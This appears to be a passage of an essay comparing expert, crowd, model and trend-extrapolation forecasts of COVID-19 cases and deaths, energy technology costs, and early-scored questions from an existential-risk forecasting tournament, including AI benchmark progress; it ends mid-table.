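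At the start of each week, the experts forecast the number of confirmed US cases at the end of it. In the first four surveys, the median of the combined forecast was on average 51% too low. Of all the results on specialists, this one looks most like exponential growth bias. Another possible explanation is that the US was expanding its very limited testing at the time, so confirmed cases could rise faster than infections.

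From 9 March the experts received weekly feedback on their forecasts. Over the last nine surveys the average gap was only 2.5%, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. The fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, was one of these nine. Recchia and colleagues report that its combined 80% range for cases on 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, but the actual number was 33,404. For 29 March the top of the range was 81,500 and the actual number was 139,061, higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible.

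McAndrew and Reich report that the combined 90% ranges contained the week-ahead figure in all 13 surveys. Both accounts can be true if a few experts gave figures high enough to extend the 90% range well beyond the 80% range. Well-calibrated 90% ranges would contain the figure all 13 times about a quarter of the time if the weeks were independent, so the result is not surprising.

Some individual forecasts were weaker than the combined forecast. McAndrew and Reich compared each expert with an "unskilled forecaster" that spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest figures any expert had proposed. When predicting cases a week ahead, the median expert did worse than this benchmark in each of the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. The benchmark takes its limits from the experts' own figures, so it is not a simple extrapolation.

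The modellers' longer-range forecasts showed that they understood what exponential growth could do. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and a 46% chance of more than 250,000. A straight-line extrapolation would not have reached such figures. The experts were too optimistic, however. The central forecasts in the five surveys that asked this question ranged from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the actual total was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted only 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

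In early May, practised generalists on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, gave a median forecast of 197,000 deaths by the end of the year, compared with 256,000 from the surveyed modellers. Both groups' 80% ranges contained the actual number. Recchia and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasters appear to have beaten infectious-disease modellers on several other COVID-19 questions, so this one result does not show that specialists were generally better.

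### Epidemic models against a no-change forecast

An epidemic model is also a kind of expert forecast, because researchers choose its assumptions and often revise it when the results look implausible (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*). In the US, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts collected forecasts from many teams in a public archive, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Its organisers added a no-change forecast, with a band of uncertainty based on past weekly changes.

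The teams gave ranges, so the organisers used the weighted interval score. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width of the range plus, if the outcome falls outside it, 2/α times the distance to the nearest end. For an 80% range of 100 to 200, α is 0.2, so the score is 100 if the outcome is 150 and 100 + 10 × 30 = 400 if the outcome is 230. The full score combines several such ranges with the error of the median forecast, and lower is better. Like the Brier score, it is proper, and it penalises both vague and overconfident forecasts.

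Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models of US COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and October 2021, including a no-change forecast. Eleven models beat the no-change forecast one week ahead, and 19 beat it four weeks ahead. Every model was less accurate at four weeks, but the no-change forecast's average score (lower is better) nearly doubled, from 35.8 to 70.1, because deaths had more time to move away from their last value.

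A combined forecast from all the eligible models did best. Its error was 39% lower than the no-change forecast's, and it was more accurate than that forecast in every state and, at the four-week horizon, in every week. Even so, models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

Cases were much harder to predict than deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so reported cases help predict deaths, but there is no equally clear early signal for cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. Only seven models beat the no-change forecast for US states, and 11 of 22 did so for the whole country. Accuracy and calibration were worse at four weeks than at one.

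Lopez and colleagues divided each state's epidemic into periods of increase, peak, decrease and nadir (the low point between waves), and compared the models with the no-change forecast's average over all four. Most models did better than this average at peaks and nadirs, and worse during increases and decreases. The no-change forecast was hard to beat when cases were changing fastest because its range of uncertainty was wide. The models often got the direction right but the speed wrong, and their ranges were too narrow to include the outcome, an error that the scoring method heavily penalized. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, even the combined forecast's 95% ranges for the following week contained the outcome in fewer than half of states and territories.

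The models were also slow to recognise a peak. They most often forecast a further increase in weeks that turned out to be peaks. After case forecasts repeatedly failed during surges, the CDC stopped publishing them in December 2021, when Omicron was producing the largest errors of the period.

Two forecasts beat a forecast of no change in all four phases. One was the Hub's combined forecast, and the other came from a team that combined three machine-learning models and chose the weights by hand each week. But that team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves.

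### People against both simple rules

The US studies did not test an exponential rule, but *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) did. It tested the rule alongside a no-change forecast, a group of human forecasters and the models over ten weeks from October to December 2020, when a second wave reached both countries. The rule repeated the latest week's percentage change if the last three weekly figures had all moved in the same direction, and otherwise forecast a plateau.

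Bosse and colleagues' human crowd was small. They recruited 32 people over a longer period, mostly from their own research centre in London, and a typical forecast averaged the views of six. Seventeen of the 32 described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology. Participants entered their forecasts on a website that initially showed the no-change forecast and let them view the data on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line.

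The table gives the average weighted interval scores. The column for combined models shows the median of the submitted forecasts, which included the crowd's.

| Forecast | Crowd | Combined models | No change | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cases, 1 week | 8,781 | 8,094 | 12,998 | 10,522 |
| German cases, 2 weeks | 22,157 | 25,017 | 25,543 | 26,195 |
| Polish cases, 1 week | 9,574 | 8,862 | 18,119 | 11,917 |
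| Polish cases, 2 weeks | 24,980 | 24,620 | 35,107 | 34,212 |
| German deaths, 1 week | 131 | 135 | 263 | 134 |
| German deaths, 2 weeks | 234 | 216 | 510 | 246 |
| Polish deaths, 1 week | 176 | 148 | 275 | 286 |
| Polish deaths, 2 weeks | 374 | 289 | 529 | 702 |

The crowd beat both simple rules in every row. Its error was 15% to 27% lower than the exponential rule's on cases, but only 2% to 5% lower on German deaths, which rose fairly steadily. A forecaster with no knowledge of epidemics could therefore have predicted those deaths almost as well by repeating the last percentage change.

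The exponential rule clearly beat the no-change forecast on cases one week ahead. Two weeks ahead, it was slightly less accurate than no change in Germany and slightly more accurate in Poland. On Polish deaths, which peaked in December, it was less accurate at both horizons. Beyond one or two weeks, almost none of the methods in the study, human or computer, meaningfully beat the no-change forecast on cases. On deaths, several models and the combined forecast still beat it at three or even four weeks.

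The test was small, covering ten weeks in two neighbouring countries, and the researchers added the exponential rule after the study had begun. The crowd's 90% ranges for cases were also much too narrow. Over the 21 weeks that Bosse and colleagues examined, they contained the outcome only 55% of the time for forecasts two weeks ahead and 38% for forecasts four weeks ahead.

Bosse and colleagues also compared the crowd with a combination of other teams' models. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% lower on cases but 26% higher on deaths. People could allow for a new lockdown before it affected the figures, but they were worse at predicting how many deaths would follow from a known number of cases, which models calculate well. According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), a UK study found the same split, and the pattern in both studies held among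 self-declared experts alone.

Familiarity with the disease may matter too. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024) describes earlier work in which a group of people beat computer models at forecasting two US flu seasons but did worse than the models on an outbreak in the Americas of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. It was new to most of the region, so the forecasters had no previous seasons to learn from.

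### Why extending the curve failed at turning points

One model that Bosse and colleagues tested was close to a pure exponential trend. It estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and then held it constant.

Suppose the reproduction number is 1.3 and each round of infection takes five days. New infections then roughly double in two weeks. If people start staying at home and the number falls to 0.9, infections drop by about a quarter instead. A forecast that assumed the number would stay at 1.3 is 2.8 times too high after two weeks and 7.8 times too high after four. The error from missing a turning point therefore grows exponentially.

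Germany had a turning point like this in November 2020. Cases had risen quickly in October, and the constant-reproduction model tracked that kind of growth slightly better than the crowd or the other teams' combined forecast, both of which were too low. A partial lockdown came into force on 2 November, and stricter criteria for testing followed on 11 November. Reported cases then stopped growing, and all the forecasts were too high, with the constant-reproduction model's the furthest off. The crowd adjusted fastest and the other teams' combined forecast slowest. When cases rose again in December, every method underestimated the increase, and when reported cases fell over Christmas, the constant-reproduction model's forecasts were again too high.

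The crowd's low forecasts in October could reflect exponential growth bias or a reasonable expectation that the government would act. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. They also penalize underestimates less than overestimates by the same factor, because they measure errors in numbers of cases. If 10,000 cases occur, a forecast that is too low by a factor of four misses by 7,500, while one that is too high by the same factor misses by 30,000. Forecasters with some exponential growth bias could therefore beat an exponential rule over a whole wave, because their lower forecasts would miss by less when growth stopped.

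Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that social distancing and similar habits would change during the forecast period. Such changes are hard to model because they depend partly on the epidemic itself. Rising deaths can make people more careful, and Cramer and colleagues add that a published forecast may influence the decisions that determine whether it comes true.

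Forecasting became easier when restrictions were fairly stable, as they were from January to April 2021. A follow-up study of that period, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), found that many models beat the no-change forecast up to four weeks ahead. Most still missed the rise in cases that March, when the more contagious Alpha variant was spreading. Only four of the 15 models explicitly allowed for more than one variant, and those four did so only in some weeks.

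During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, published forecasts from experts and models tended to be too high, the opposite of the mistake experts made in early 2020. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that only 37% of the Ebola forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred.

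## Do experts or fitted trends better predict the cost of new technologies?

Some technologies have become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades, whereas an epidemic can stop growing within weeks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give the example of solar panels, which cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Adjusted for inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330.

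Long, steady cost trends should favour extrapolation. For energy technologies, fitted trends have predicted costs more accurately than surveyed experts, though both methods mostly underestimated how fast costs would fall. But most of the evidence comes from technologies that succeeded, and extrapolation did no better than experts on wind power.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers usually extrapolate costs with one of two rules. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage a year:

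cost after t years = cost today × e^(−at)

Wright's law comes from a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright on the cost of aeroplanes. Here cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling is called the learning rate, which is 20% if w is 0.32.

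If costs fall with experience, as in Wright's law, a government can make solar power cheaper by getting more of it built. This wouldn't work under Moore's law, in which costs fall with time whatever anyone does.

Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, and Moore's law, which predicts it from time, give the same forecast as long as production grows at a constant rate. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year and both laws fit the data perfectly. If cumulative production then starts taking six years to double, Wright's law puts the cost twelve years later at 64% of its level when the slowdown began, while Moore's law puts it at 41%.

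Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, though the gap widened slightly at long horizons.

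The gap was small because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws were nearly indistinguishable in the data. The hindcasts also favored Wright's law, which predicts cost from production, because they used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the rules, so accuracy depended much more on the technology than on the rule.

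*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports only a slight advantage for Wright's law. Forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would cancel little of the error.

More complicated rules can do worse. Nagy and colleagues tested a rule that combined Moore's law with Wright's. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the main comparison. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for performance rather than cost. Its model uses four measures of a technology's past advances to estimate the chance that its best performance will improve in a given year. When the researchers added twenty indicators about the products on the market, the model's rankings of which technologies would advance were worse in most of the 19 test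 years, and its higher probabilities were overconfident.

### How wrong a trend forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond add an error band to Moore's law forecasts by treating the law as a random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and assumes it will continue for h years.

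The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New noise arrives every year and accumulates, which contributes hσ² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the h years, which contributes h²σ²/m. Together they give

error variance ≈ σ²(h + h²/m)

If a technology's cost has been falling by 10% a year, with σ = 0.1 and data on 20 past changes, the central forecast for ten years ahead is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of today's cost. The error variance is 0.01 × (10 + 100/20) = 0.15, so the standard deviation is 0.39 on a logarithmic scale. That is a factor of e^0.39, or about 1.5, in either direction. The table shows how the range changes with the horizon and the amount of data.

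| Past changes (m) | Years ahead (h) | Central forecast, % of today's cost | One-standard-deviation factor | Range, % of today's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 35 | 1.5 | 24 to 51 |
| 5 | 10 | 35 | 1.7 | 20 to 60 |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 1.9 | 6 to 23 |
| 5 | 20 | 12 | 2.7 | 4 to 33 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the noise cancels out more slowly than independent noise would. Allowing for this raises the factor in the first row of the table from 1.5 to about 1.7.

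With that correction, the spread of the errors matched the model well. There was some evidence that costs tended to fall slightly less than the trend implied at horizons beyond 11 years, but few data series were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules has since been partly tested. It started from $0.82 a watt in 2013 and projected a fall of about 10% a year, giving a central forecast of about 30 cents for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at about 26 cents, well within the forecast's range. The forecast is in 2013 dollars and the later estimate is in 2020 dollars, so the real fall was a little larger than these figures suggest. Farmer and Lafond also gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

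### Surveyed experts against the two laws

Cost forecasts from specialists usually come from expert elicitation, a structured survey in which each expert gives a range of possible future costs and says how likely they are. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such surveys with four forecasting methods based on Moore's or Wright's law. They made the trend forecasts as if from various past years, then checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019.

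Only six technologies had both survey results and cost records. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, lists them as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water.

The trend methods did better on both measures. Their central forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Their ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The experts' ranges were too narrow, as experts' ranges were in Tetlock's tournaments and in the early surveys about COVID-19.

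Both methods underestimated progress, with central forecasts above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector during this period in ways that neither past data nor the experts had captured.

That explanation also weakens the comparison, because if the same policies pushed down the cost of several technologies at once, six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests. No forecast looked more than ten years ahead. The experts made their forecasts before the outcome was known, whereas the researchers calculated the trend forecasts afterwards. The two laws are decades old, so the researchers had little room to tailor them to the result, but a forecaster in 2010 might have fitted them to different data. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological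 change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the work, the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in all or most cases.

Meng and colleagues also published 2030 forecasts for ten technologies. The experts' ranges are again generally narrower than those of the trend methods. The trend methods predict lower costs than the experts do for more modular technologies, which can be built from many small identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. If the experts know something about large, complicated plants that can't be inferred from past costs, their 2030 forecasts for those plants should prove more accurate than the trend methods' forecasts.

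### Why extrapolation did no better on wind

A 2015 survey asked wind specialists for low, middle and high forecasts of the levelised cost of electricity, which is the average cost of each unit a plant produces over its lifetime, including construction and financing. Costs were supposed to have only a 10% chance of falling below the low forecast.

Wiser, Rand and colleagues found in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) that the cost of wind power had fallen faster than even the typical expert's low forecast. Between 2014 and 2019, it fell by 28% to 36% onshore and by 28% to 49% offshore, depending on the estimate.

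The experts in the survey had been told to ignore changes in interest rates and material prices, both of which then fell. Wiser and colleagues calculate that these falls explain only a small part of the error on onshore wind. The experts also correctly regarded larger turbines as the most important way to cut costs, but underestimated how quickly turbines would grow. Within five years, turbines had grown almost half as much as the experts expected over sixteen.

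For onshore wind, an extrapolation using Wright's law would have missed by about as much as the experts did. Costs had historically fallen 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, and the experts' middle forecast was consistent with that rate. From 2014 to 2019, costs actually fell 35% to 46% per doubling.

Experts predicted the cost of offshore wind better than extrapolation because they expected the trend to reverse. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would probably have predicted further increases. The experts correctly predicted that costs would start to fall, but underestimated how fast.

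For offshore wind, the more accurate forecasters tended to be those the researchers had identified in advance as leading experts. For onshore wind, they tended to have broad knowledge of whole wind projects or of several world regions, not just of particular components. This resembles Tetlock's finding about foxes, though the survey did not measure thinking style. The more accurate experts also left a wider gap between their low and middle forecasts. Accuracy did not depend on whether experts worked for a company, a university or a government.

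When the researchers surveyed 140 experts in 2020, the middle forecast for onshore wind implied a learning rate of about 13%. The experts started from the new, lower costs but expected progress to return to roughly its old pace. They predicted about the same percentage reductions as the 2015 group had.

Caution about the recent trend turned out to be sensible for offshore wind, because extending the steep fall of 2014 to 2019 would have missed the later rise in costs. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, reports that the Swedish energy company Vattenfall abandoned a contract for a 1.4-gigawatt UK offshore project in July 2023, citing a 40% rise in costs. The Danish developer Ørsted raised similar concerns and withdrew from a project in the United States.

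### Official solar projections

The most one-sided evidence comes from solar power. Many governments rely on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Like epidemic models, they reflect many decisions by the specialists who build them. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

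These differences become very large over ten years. The table also includes a no-change forecast and a trend of 10% decline a year, roughly how fast solar costs had been falling for several decades.

| Forecast made in 2010 | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020, % of 2010 cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 100 |
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77 |
| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | 54 |
| Long-run trend | about 10% | 35 |
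| Actual | 15% | 20 |

The average projection beat the no-change forecast, but the long-run trend was far more accurate than any of the 2,905 projections. Way and colleagues also mention a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010, that used Wright's law. It was much closer to the actual costs than any projection made at the time by these modelling teams or the International Energy Agency.

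The modellers meant their projections to show what would happen under particular climate policies, not to forecast. But many of the models contained Wright's law, which the modellers overrode with limits on how quickly solar power could spread and "floor costs" below which its cost could never fall. Without such limits, a model that accounts for future savings may project solar power spreading impossibly fast. The modellers had little evidence about where to set the limits, however, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The projections were more accurate for mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

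Way and colleagues used Wright's law to hindcast the costs of solar, wind and batteries, and most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The hindcasts used the actual growth in deployment, so they tested only the link between deployment and cost. The official projections had underestimated deployment as well.

*Clean technology cost projections* (2025), which describes a new collection of cost data, cites recent studies showing that many cost projections for solar power and batteries are still too high.

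### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Fitted trends look good partly because researchers test them on technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They used all the data to decide this, including years that came after many of the hindcasts, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, so an invention that companies soon abandoned was unlikely to enter the sample.

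Way and colleagues write that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal costs about what it did in the late nineteenth century, because better mining methods have only made up for the loss of easily reached deposits. Companies have used carbon capture and storage, the subject of some XPT forecasts, for 50 years, but its costs have not fallen.

This is a strong objection to assuming that a new technology will get cheaper as solar power did, but a weaker one to extrapolation, because a trend fitted to coal prices is almost flat and correctly predicts little change. Extrapolation is less reliable when costs start to fall and then stop, or when there are too few past figures to show a trend.

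Specialists in solar and wind power underestimated progress, but those who forecast nuclear costs were far too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite a review which found that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs had been too low by roughly a factor of three for decades. The cost of US nuclear electricity rose by a factor of two or three over several decades, so a rule predicting that every technology would become cheaper would also have done badly. A trend fitted to the rising costs might have been closer, although Farmer and Lafond did not test one.

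Experts have a clearer advantage with technologies so new that there are no cost records to extrapolate. CMCC notes that their opinions are often the only information available. Researchers can also ask experts about the technology itself and use a formula to forecast its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex each part of a technology was and how much builders had to adapt it to each site. The researchers then used the learning rates of older technologies with similar ratings. They checked the method against the cost histories of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, and the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. However, those costs were already known, and a wide enough range will overlap with almost anything. Forecasts of future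 costs would be a better test.

### Choosing what to extrapolate

Even an established technology can have several plausible trends. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law very closely, but with faster learning since about 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, assuming the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that forecasts for water electrolysis can differ considerably even with the same learning rate. A forecaster has to decide, for example, whether manufacturers in one country learn from production in another, and whether a plant's supporting equipment gets cheaper along with its cells.

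Baumgärtner and Farmer gathered about 20,000 cost figures for solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68, then separated the cost of the modules or turbines from other costs, such as installation and permits. In solar power, both kinds of cost have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of wind power have not fallen in almost three decades.

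When one part of a cost falls and another does not, a trend fitted to the total overstates future declines. Suppose a wind farm costs 100. Half of that is for turbines, which get 4% cheaper each year, and the other half never changes. After ten years the total is 83. Extending that rate of decline for another twenty years gives 58, but the correct total is 65, and the fixed half keeps the total from ever falling below 50.

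On this basis, Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that onshore wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. In 2022, Farmer and other researchers had written that they knew of no evidence for floor costs. Modellers had assumed the old floors for solar power, while the new floor for wind comes from a measured trend. The wind floor is still an extrapolation, and it will be wrong if installation and other costs start to fall.

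Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar power will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law in plausible scenarios. The forecasts differ because Wright's law predicts slower cost reductions once growth in production slows. If solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer say it is still an open question which law is better, because almost all the data used to test them come from periods when production was still growing exponentially.

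## What happened when the existential risk tournament's first questions were scored?

The studies of energy costs compared trend lines with forecasts by experts in one industry. The XPT put the same questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological threats to domain experts and superforecasters. In September 2025, its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, released *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

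Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat a no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, though other accounts reverse those two numbers.

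Most of the experts worked in universities, research labs or think tanks. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements, according to comments under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's launch post. This is a firmer test of expertise than the self-ratings in Tetlock's study of nuclear proliferation. But the organisers warned that the experts, who were volunteers, did not necessarily represent their fields. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats human extinction as one of the most important problems.

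The process had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again and resubmitted their forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Forecasts for 2100 could not be scored soon enough to reward participants, so the organisers also tried paying bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

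*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months to persuade each other, but neither side changed the other's views much. The experts began and ended more pessimistic about the long run, especially about AI.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the launch post, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. This participant's team consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because complicated disagreements were hard to resolve in comment threads. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems made the XPT a weak test of whether experts and superforecasters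 forecast better together than apart.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions, and the institute counts 172. The institute probably counted each date or part of a question separately, since many questions asked about several years. The 38 that had resolved covered biological weapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The scored forecasts were made at most about three years ahead. That is further ahead than for most questions in the IARPA tournament, but short for a study of threats to human survival.

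### The overall scores

The Forecasting Research Institute reports accuracy differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores were spread. The table shows these differences as percentiles. The institute gives the percentiles for the public, and the others are based on the assumption that participants' scores followed a bell curve.

| Comparison | Gap, in standard deviations | Equivalent percentiles |
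|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against least accurate | 0.18 | 57th against 50th |
| Median participant against educated public | 1.82 | 50th against 3rd |
| Median of participants' forecasts against an individual's | about 1 | 84th against 50th |

The gap between the groups was not statistically significant. If groups of 80 and 89 people had equal skill, luck would typically produce a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, and a gap would have to reach about 0.3 to be significant. The XPT could therefore have failed to detect a modest advantage for either group, but its results rule out a large one, at least on this mix of questions. Experts forecasting within their own fields did about as well as superforecasters with no special training in those fields, much as specialists and outsiders had scored nearly the same in Tetlock's first tournament.

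The public did much worse than the participants. Some of that gap may be due to effort, because the public answered a survey while the participants had months to research and revise their forecasts.

Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and extrapolating the trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate. If individual accuracy followed a bell curve, the median would beat roughly 84% of individuals. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

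### AI moved faster than either group expected

Four of the AI questions show how far the forecasts fell short. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (mathematics competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

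The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Average log score (lower is better) | 2.60 | 1.55 |

AI systems did better than the forecasters expected on all three benchmarks. This suggests a bias, because unbiased forecasters would probably have guessed too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. Giving a low probability to a particular score isn't always a mistake, since a forecaster who thinks many scores are possible will give each one only a small probability.

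The experts did clearly better on these four questions. Multiplied together, the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes are about 65 times as high as the superforecasters'. That would be very strong evidence of greater skill if the questions were independent, but rapid improvement in language models, the technology behind chatbots, was behind all four outcomes. The experts therefore deserve credit for being less surprised by one large development rather than for four separate successes.

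Some of the AI experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In July 2022, around the time participants submitted their first forecasts, the language model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Even so, the superforecasters' first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, says the superforecasters had failed to predict Minerva, though some may also have run out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva before the deadline.

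The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the final stage, but not by enough. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. Steinhardt then used the latest predictions on Metaculus to check the XPT forecasts for 2024. A well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile has a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus gave the following chances of exceeding the XPT groups' figures:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters' 95th percentile | AI experts' 95th percentile |
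|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 25% | about 15% |
| MMLU | about 50% | about 30% |

The experts gave narrower ranges, which should have made their upper limits easier to exceed. They still did better because their central forecasts were higher. Their median forecast for MATH in 2024, for example, was 80%.

In 2021, forecasters on another platform predicted that the best MATH score in mid-2022 would be 12.7%. The actual figure was 50.3%. At least one XPT participant cited these numbers to warn the others against underestimating progress again.

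In a comment on Steinhardt's post, an XPT participant said they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew the unreleased GPT-4's result. Other commenters argued about whether people with secret information should use it in forecasting contests. If the best-informed members of an expert panel have promised to keep what they know secret, the panel's forecasts will be less accurate than its members' combined knowledge would allow.

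The Olympiad result was partly luck. Systems from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one more of the six had been very hard, the systems would probably have missed gold, and a forecast of 2.3% would have looked reasonable for another year. But this doesn't do much to excuse the forecast, because if existing systems could already solve problems as hard as those five, AI had already become better at mathematics than most participants expected.

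### Climate technology moved more slowly

The participants made the opposite mistake about two climate technologies. One was hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which could replace fossil fuels in some industries. The other was direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from the air. The table compares the median forecasts for 2024 with the outcomes.

| In 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
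|---|---|---|---|
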